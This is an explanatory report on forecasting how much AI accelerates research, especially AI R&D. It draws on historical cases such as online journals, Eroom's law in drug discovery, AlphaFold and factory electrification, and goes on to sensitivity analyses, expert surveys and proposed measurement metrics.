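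Online journals later made the literature much easier to search. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, used a database of 34 million articles to test how this changed what researchers cited. As more of a journal's issues came online, researchers cited fewer distinct articles from it, and the ones they cited were newer. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a publishing blog, reports that the number of distinct articles cited fell by 14 per cent for each additional year online. Evans's explanation is that readers who follow links soon reach the articles everybody else cites, without coming across the unexpected ones they would find by browsing a printed volume.

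A press account in Open Access News (2008) reports a forecast that five more years online would cut the number of articles cited in the average journal from 600 to 200 a year. That is steeper than a yearly fall of 14 per cent, which would leave about 280.

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault replied in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2008) that citations were spreading out. They examined more than 27 million papers and calculated the smallest share of each year's papers that accounted for 80 per cent of the citations. In medicine this share rose from 24 per cent in 1990 to 33 per cent in 2005, and in the social sciences from 19 to 28 per cent.

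Both findings could be true, because Larivière and colleagues didn't test the effect of online access. Longer reference lists, for instance, could have spread citations faster than online search concentrated them. But any narrowing caused by online search was too weak to show up in science as a whole.

AI search may even broaden what people read. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the preprints that people reached through Bing and Google before and after Microsoft added an AI chat to Bing in February 2023. Relative to Google users, Bing users opened books 26 per cent more often after the change, as well as newer and less-cited papers. None of these citation studies measured whether researchers made more discoveries.

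### Cheaper experiments in drug discovery

Drug companies' tools have been getting cheaper for more than half a century, but the results have been discouraging. In high-throughput screening, robots test huge numbers of compounds against a protein involved in a disease. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, by Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), reports that the cost of these tests had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s. A chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year as in the early 1980s, and DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

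Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, falling around 80-fold in total. This trend became known as Eroom's law, which reverses the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

Amdahl's law explains why cheap screening didn't help more. If the steps that became ten times cheaper had made up a tenth of the cost of a new drug, the total would have fallen by only 9 per cent. But a bottleneck can't explain why the total rose. Scannell and colleagues suggest four causes:

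- A new drug has to improve on all the existing ones, many of which are now cheap.
- Regulators have demanded more evidence after each safety failure.
- Companies with high profits spent too freely.
- The industry overestimated how well mass screening would identify drugs that work in patients.

The first three would have made drugs more expensive with or without better tools, so the decline might have been steeper without cheap screening. The fourth implies that cheap screening could itself do harm by replacing slower methods that were better at identifying successful drugs.

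A slightly less accurate test can outweigh the benefit of screening many more compounds. Suppose a company tests 10,000 compounds and develops the one with the best score. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the chosen compound will on average be 1.93 standard deviations better than a typical one. If a cheaper test lets the company screen 100,000 compounds but has a correlation of only 0.4 with true quality, the average advantage falls to 1.75 standard deviations. To make up for the worse test, the company would have to screen about a million compounds, a hundred times the original number. Scannell and Jim Bosley reached the same conclusion with a more detailed model in 2016.

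The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. Michael Ringel and colleagues, including Scannell, argued in 2020 that one reason was better information, such as genetic evidence that a protein contributes to a disease. If so, choosing better targets did more for the industry than testing more compounds.

### Cheaper prediction

AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. DeepMind released free predictions for 365,000 proteins in July 2021 and expanded the collection to more than 200 million a year later.

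Laboratories deposit the protein structures they solve in a public archive, so several teams could study AlphaFold's effect using much the same data. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares the number of deposits before and after AlphaFold's release. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compares proteins according to how much of their structure AlphaFold predicts with confidence. *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study done for the Innovation Growth Lab with support from Google DeepMind, compares researchers who built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists.

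| Study | Effect on experimental structures | Effect on other research |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Total almost unchanged | 16–25% more papers on previously unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones; no clear rise in early drug tests |
| Mohnen and Gans | 41% more for proteins with full coverage; no rise in first structures | Not the focus of the study |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | 45–49% more from researchers who built on AlphaFold | 2.5% more papers per researcher, 5.1% more per laboratory |

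The results in the middle column seem to contradict each other, partly because the 41 per cent is a relative gain. If laboratories moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, the second group would show an increase even if the total stayed the same. Such a shift can't be the whole explanation, because Hill and Stein found that the average confidence of AlphaFold's predictions for newly deposited proteins fell slightly. The studies also treat near-duplicate deposits and earlier trends differently. The researchers who built on AlphaFold may have been about to solve more structures anyway, although Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched them with others who had similar records.

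Experimenters did use AlphaFold's predictions. The most common way to interpret X-ray data starts from a similar known structure, but a predicted one also works. By early 2024, when Hill and Stein's data end, more than half of the structures solved this way for proteins without a close known relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

Yet experimenters still had to produce and purify each protein and, for X-ray work, grow it into crystals. A good prediction at the end of that process doesn't help if the protein failed to crystallise. Mohnen and Gans note that in one large American programme before AlphaFold, fewer than 3 per cent of the chosen proteins led to deposited structures.

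The benefit was clearer for biologists who use protein structures but don't solve them. By 2024, research on proteins whose structure AlphaFold had revealed for the first time had risen 35 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with known structures. Drug research had not seen a similar increase, though that estimate is noisy. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists first have to learn what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease. That work still takes years of experiments in cells and animals.

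Mohnen and Gans raise a longer-term problem. Laboratories increasingly studied how known proteins change shape or bind to other molecules, and less often solved structures of entirely new kinds. This work is useful, but future AI systems will learn from the structures that laboratories solve, and they will have less data on other areas if researchers focus on those where current AI predictions are good.

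### Papers by researchers who use AI

Language models help with many steps at once, so their effect on output could be larger. Kusumegi and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They left out the core AI fields. They trained a classifier to detect abstracts probably written with a language model's help, then compared authors' output before and after their first such abstract with that of similar authors who had none. Adopters' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 per cent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 per cent on SSRN (social science).

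These increases seem too large to come from faster writing alone. SciNet, the task list used in Anthropic's study of scientists, puts writing and communication at 16 per cent of research time. If every paper still needed the same amount of other work, instant writing would raise output by only 19 per cent. AI may have helped with coding and reading too, or researchers may have divided the same findings among more papers.

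The method could also exaggerate the effect. An author who happens to write many papers in one year has more chances to be flagged by the detector, so a burst of output can coincide with apparent adoption even if AI had no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't present their estimates as causal. However, writing had clearly been an obstacle for some people. The largest gain, 89 per cent, was among biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom have to publish in a second language.

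More papers also mean more work for reviewers, who can no longer rely on complex prose as a sign of a good paper. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, so AI research has this problem too.

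*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identifies about 311,000 that used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning rather than chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

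The threefold difference between people can't be read as a researcher uplift of 3, because scientists at well-funded laboratories are more likely to use AI and would publish more even without it. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared people with similar early careers, but that comparison can't account for differences in ambition or access to good data. Team size suggests a smaller gain. AI papers had an average of 5.6 authors, compared with 6.9 for other papers, which would mean about 1.24 times as many papers per person if the papers were equally good and took equally long.

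Collectively, AI papers have a narrower focus. Hao and colleagues mapped papers in a mathematical space that places similar subjects close together. A batch of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of this space than a batch of other papers, and later papers that built on AI work engaged less with each other. They conclude that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data. But AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so the figure mainly reflects a difference between two kinds of research, not a narrowing of science as a whole by nearly 5 per cent. James Evans, who found narrower citation after journals went online, is a co-author. As with online journals, a tendency within one group of papers need not dominate science as a whole.

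One widely quoted estimate should not be used. In late 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials. Prominent economists praised it. In May 2025 MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The data supposedly came from one unnamed company, so outsiders couldn't check them. With AlphaFold, rival teams could test each other's conclusions on public data, and their disagreements give forecasters a fairer idea of the uncertainty than a single striking figure.

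### Why the gains can arrive late

Even a very useful technology may take decades to raise productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories switched to electricity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines. Their share didn't reach half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew quickly.

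At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. This saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Much of this change came only after old buildings and equipment wore out, because tearing down a good factory to make it made little sense.

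Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related statistical effect, the "productivity J-curve". When companies adopt a new technology, they spend time on training, new procedures and software. Statisticians count the cost of this work but largely miss the value of what it creates, so measured productivity dips at first and later rises steeply.

Suppose that four people in a research group of 20 spend a year building tools for coding agents, and the group's output falls to 20 per cent below normal. The next year all 20 do research, and the tools raise output to 50 per cent above normal. Researchers who studied the group at the end of the first year would conclude that AI had made it less productive. If they compared the two years, they would find growth of 88 per cent, although the true gain is 50 per cent. The same problem could distort METR's comparison of Anthropic's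 recent pace with its earlier one, if staff spent much of the earlier period building tools.

Frontier AI companies have fewer reasons to wait than factory owners did. They don't have to replace buildings, and their researchers went from hardly using agents to using them heavily within months. Academic scientists may take longer. Anthropic's trial with social scientists found more projects but no more papers. This fits the early part of a J-curve, but a permanent bottleneck would produce the same result.

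### How well these cases fit AI research

AlphaFold took over one step of a long physical process. AI experiments are digital, so a coding agent can write the code, start the run and analyse the result without waiting for lab work such as protein purification. The 2.5 per cent increase in papers among AlphaFold users is therefore probably too low an estimate of researcher uplift at an AI company.

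AI researchers also get feedback much faster than drug developers. A drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach patients, so a company can rely on a misleading test for a long time before finding out. AI companies train new models several times a year, so they can notice sooner that a promising idea has failed. This should help them avoid a decline as long as the one in drug discovery.

But fast feedback from a small experiment can mislead. An agent that tries hundreds of changes on a small model is running something like a drug screen, and the screen's value depends on how well the small results predict the effects on a frontier model. A small test would have undervalued the transformer, for example, because most of its benefit appears in large runs. If agents run ten times as many small tests but the tests become somewhat less predictive, a company could end up with worse ideas than before,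 as in the example with 100,000 compounds.

Large training runs are the closest equivalent of clinical trials, since they are expensive and cheaper tests can't fully replace them. Unlike drug companies, AI companies can afford more of them as chips improve. AI could also help predict the outcome of a large run from smaller ones, and such predictions would be more like finding better drug targets than screening more compounds.

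Dependence on compute also affects who benefits. BITNET helped middle-ranked universities by letting them work with better-equipped groups. An academic with coding agents can do much more of the programming but still can't test an idea at the scale of a frontier model, and the companies with the chips have little reason to share them. The gains in AI research may therefore be more concentrated than those from BITNET.

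The direction of research could matter as much as its speed. Agents do best when a program can score the result, which gives companies a reason to shift effort towards easily measured improvements. If AlphaFold is a guide, companies could make rapid progress on familiar problems while fewer people look for the next idea as important as the transformer. A capability index could rise quickly for several years before anyone noticed this shift.

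## How uncertain the forecasts are

Earlier tools give a rough idea of how large the gains might be, but forecasters still have to estimate the gains for AI research from inputs that nobody has measured well. They can try different values for each input to see how much it changes the estimate.

### Changing one input at a time

The calculation needs four numbers, each given here with the range a reasonable person could defend: the share of time that literature work and coding took before AI (35 to 70 per cent), the task speedup on that work (2 to 10), the elasticity of substitution between that work and everything else (0 to 1), and labour's exponent in the formula for algorithmic research (0.3 to 0.8). The calculation assumes that compute for experiments stays fixed and that AI doesn't speed up the rest of the researcher's work.

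With all four inputs at their lowest values, algorithmic research goes 1.06 times as fast as without AI. With all four at their highest, it goes 3.6 times as fast. For a midpoint, take the earlier example of a researcher with a time share of 55 per cent and a fivefold speedup, and add an elasticity of 0.5 and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. Research then goes 1.49 times as fast. The table changes one input at a time from that midpoint:

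| Input | Range | Research speed at the low end | Research speed at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour exponent | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.79 |
| Task speedup | 2x to 10x | 1.21 | 1.68 |
| Time share | 35% to 70% | 1.27 | 1.71 |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0 to 1 | 1.38 | 1.63 |

The labour exponent matters slightly more than any other input, and no trial of AI tools measures it. Even if an experiment showed that the task speedup was exactly 5, the forecast would still range from 1.10 to 2.46 because of the other three inputs.

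The elasticity matters least here, and a forecaster can almost ignore it today, but it becomes more important as tools improve. With a 40-fold speedup, raising the elasticity from 0 to 1 raises the result from 1.53 to 3.05, a wider range than the exponent produces. The elasticity may therefore be the most important input to a forecast for 2028.

The extremes are unlikely if the inputs are independent. Giving each input its low, middle and high value makes 81 combinations. Research goes between 1.2 and 2 times as fast in 48 of them, and more than three times as fast in only one.

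If two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, the midpoint forecast raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.33. This is close to the factor of 1.32 estimated as AI's part of the acceleration when METR included all developers' models. METR's figure for Anthropic alone implies a factor of 1.72. Reaching that with the middle elasticity and exponent would require reading and coding to take up 70 per cent of research time and AI to make them ten times faster. Alternatively, AI may already be speeding up work that this exercise assumes it doesn't affect.

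### Today's value and next year's

Researcher uplift at Anthropic might now be 1.6, as Rush's example implies, or 3.8, which METR's slope would require under Greenblatt's assumptions. Better records of the present could narrow that range, but they wouldn't fully supply the growth rate that a forecast for next year also needs.

Suppose that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding, or every ten months. After a year, the possible values are:

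| Uplift today | Gain doubles every ten months | Gain doubles every five months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 3.8 | 7.4 | 15.8 |

The highest value for today is 2.4 times the lowest, and the highest value for a year later is almost 7 times the lowest. However, a forecaster can predict growth correctly even from the wrong starting level. For example, if staff overstate their uplift by the same factor in every survey, their answers are too high but the ratio between any two surveys is still correct.

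The choice of curve also adds uncertainty. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A straight line through those points reaches 90 per cent in September 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve, which economists often use to model the spread of a technology, reaches it in January 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

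After full automation, the main unknown is the return to research. Progress keeps accelerating without more chips only if this return is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of it for three areas of AI research. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

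Small changes within those intervals change the forecast a lot. Averaged over the three areas, the estimates are 1.40 for the effect of extra research labour (λ) and 1.01 for how quickly ideas get harder to find (1 − φ in the earlier formula). With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. If λ were 1.11, the same rise would take about five years. If λ were below 1.01, progress would slow down.

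The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They come from years when compute grew quickly, so some gains attributed to algorithms may have needed more chips, which would make the return look too high. They mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the return look too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting published authors, which can push the estimates up or down.

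### What experts and forecasters expect

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

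METR then asked the forecasters to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. The two groups therefore disagreed more about whether AI would become that capable than about what would happen if it did. Supposing that AI had beaten humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks made little difference to the forecasts, because many participants already expected it to. The expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

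These medians come from very few people, and on several questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. Some participants seem to have understood "threefold acceleration" differently from METR, despite a detailed definition.

Larger surveys have since asked about narrower milestones. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its spring 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. In METR's pilot, superforecasters had been more cautious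 than experts, so neither group consistently expects faster progress than the other.

The panel also predicted the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the trend before 2024. The more recent doubling time of four months would give more than six hours.

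Forecasts also seem to depend on where the forecaster works. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

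The wording of a question can matter even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND research organisation, discusses a large survey of AI researchers that asked about two similar milestones. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but few people would expect adoption to take another 69 years.

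Individual forecasts can be very wide too. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, so someone who expects full automation to take more than a decade can still take a very fast outcome seriously. The experts in the 2025 pilot had given the same 20 per cent to a much weaker event, a threefold acceleration, though this comparison involves different people.

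### Why new evidence doesn't settle the disagreement

Toner and colleagues found that participants in the Georgetown workshop often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of research, each gain speeds up the next, and bottlenecks soon give way.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share of research, but each round of improvement yields too little to drive the next one, and capabilities level off.
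- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates coding and experiments, but progress can go only as fast as the work that people still have to do.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Forecasters can reconcile each model of AI progress with results that seem to contradict it. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. Similarly, growing automation could be the start of an explosion in AI progress, or it could mean that the tasks that are easiest to specify and check are running out.

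It is also hard to tell the models apart with current data because their predictions are still close together. With a fivefold speedup, the uplifts under Amdahl's law and Cobb-Douglas are too similar to distinguish using staff surveys and code counts. At a speedup of 40, one uplift would be more than three times the other, so even a poor measurement could be enough to distinguish them, but by then progress might already be much faster.

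Changes in how researchers spend their time would help show sooner which model is right. Their weeks should fill up with kinds of work that hardly existed before if the expanding-pie model is right, or with the old unautomated tasks if Amdahl's law applies. Toner and colleagues recommend tracking whether researchers keep having to take on new types of work that are hard to automate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

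Few forecasts of research acceleration have come due. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a general weakness of AI forecasting, because without them nobody can check whether events that a forecaster called 20 per cent likely happened about a fifth of the time. The available record includes both overestimates and underestimates.

AI 2027, published in April 2025, put its multiplier on algorithmic progress at 1.05 for December 2024, 1.13 for April 2025, 1.21 for August and 1.30 for December. In late 2024 the forecasters had polled four researchers at frontier companies, who estimated that AI sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2. The forecasters suspected that respondents hadn't fully allowed for the limits set by compute, and at least two seemed to confuse researchers' productivity with the overall pace. Another respondent, who answered by March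 2025, put the figure at 2.

Even the schedule's 1.13 for April 2025 looked too high after METR's first trial that spring found that experienced developers were slower with AI. By late 2026 the schedule looked too low. If AI alone made Anthropic's overall progress 1.72 times as fast, and two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, then algorithmic progress was about 2.1 times as fast. The same calculation with the all-developer figure gives about 1.5. Both are averages since October 2025, so they aren't exactly comparable to the schedule's 1.30 for December. Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

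The AI 2027 forecasters, by contrast, lowered their predicted speedups when they revised their model in December 2025. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the original schedule was closer than the revision to what happened in 2026.

| Forecast | Prediction | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Economists and machine-learning experts, on METR's first trial | AI would cut developers' time by 38% to 39% | Tasks took 19% longer |
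| Median expert on the panel, late 2025 | 33% on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2030 | A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Greenblatt, on 2026 | Overall progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast | METR's main estimate was 1.9, or 1.4 with all developers |

The second row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. The median expert expected a score of 14 per cent in 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, reaching the level forecast for 2030. The test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five, and other models had already solved three between them. The miss was therefore less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

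Greenblatt's forecast is harder to judge because it was far below METR's main estimate but only slightly below the all-developer figure. In 2025 Greenblatt had also put about a 15 per cent chance on AI more than doubling the pace of progress once it could do eight-hour engineering tasks fairly reliably, so one surprising year is weak evidence that Greenblatt forecasts badly.

People overestimated how much AI would help developers in early 2025, then underestimated both benchmark scores and the pace of progress in 2026. Discounting every claim about AI in response to the first error would have made the second one worse, so forecasts of what a model can do and forecasts of how much it helps people need separate corrections.

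### Errors that several forecasts share

Many estimates of research acceleration share data, assumptions and people, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates. Forecasters become more confident when several methods give similar answers. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that the shift towards earlier dates across independent methods strengthens the signal.

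Kwa and Rush both start from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code, so a mistake in that count would affect both estimates. Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's staff survey. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents, which also convert METR's slope into researcher uplift. If labour's true exponent is 0.3, every calculation that uses 0.55 is wrong in the same direction.

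The forecasters also discuss and check each other's work. Chan, Winter and their co-authors, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, thank Cunningham, Greenblatt and Cheryl Wu for comments. The RAND study calls for independent validation of influential models, and its acknowledgments include Cotra and Kokotajlo. These conversations probably remove many individual mistakes, but they can also spread a shared assumption. Kwa notes that Claude, but no second person, checked the mathematics behind the code-based estimate.

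If forecasters share some of their error, a range based on their disagreement will be too narrow, because it leaves out the shared part. Suppose five estimates each have a typical error of 40 per cent. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a typical error of 18 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 31 per cent, and adding more estimates of the same kind could not bring it below 28 per cent.

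Correlation between the input estimates also makes the extreme results in the four-input exercise more likely. Someone who overestimates AI's usefulness will probably choose both a high task speedup and a high elasticity, while someone who has seen several failed AI projects may choose low values for both.

Outsiders have trouble finding shared errors because the companies hold most of the relevant data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. For the October assessment, METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

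Outside forecasters' access to the most capable AI systems may get worse. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Outside forecasters would then be testing weaker models than the ones used to do the research.

### Which measurements would narrow the range

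Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. About half concern how well people oversee AI research. The others, together with one of the oversight metrics, bear on the inputs of the forecast:

| Input | Metric that would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | Trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Skilled participants are expensive, and results depend on the choice of tasks |
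| Quality of the work | Share of AI-produced code and analysis that turns out to have defects | Companies have to label and follow each piece of work |
| Time share | Software that records how researchers spend their time | Privacy, and missing records from before AI |
| Researcher uplift | Regular staff surveys for each kind of work | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Labour exponent | Compute's share of research spending, and what the compute is for | Commercial secrecy |
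| Pace of progress | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score | May require new training runs |

A company could estimate the elasticity between tasks from two metrics together, though not from any single one. It would need the speedup on literature and coding, measured in a trial, and the share of the week researchers spend on that work once AI has sped it up, taken from its records. In the earlier example, the lower the elasticity, the smaller that share. The estimate assumes that people divide their time sensibly.

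Spending data could also help estimate labour's exponent, the most influential parameter in the forecast. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula, if a company gets as much research as possible for its money, the share of its budget spent on each input equals that input's exponent. If staff cost 30 per cent of the research budget and compute 70 per cent, labour's exponent seems to be 0.3.

But some of that compute runs AI agents that do researchers' work, so it should count as labour. If agents use 20 per cent of the budget and experiments use 50 per cent, the exponent on labour is 0.5. With the midpoint uplift of 2.06, the estimated speed-up in research then rises from 1.24 times to 1.44 times. This is why Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report separately what they spend on staff, compute for experiments and compute for AI agents.

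Chan, Padarath and colleagues think companies could calculate compute's share of their spending relatively easily. They suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. A total would hide differences between companies, but outsiders could use it to check an exponent that is currently a guess. Chan, Winter and colleagues write that, as of September 2026, mandatory reporting rules either didn't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or didn't specify which indicators to report.
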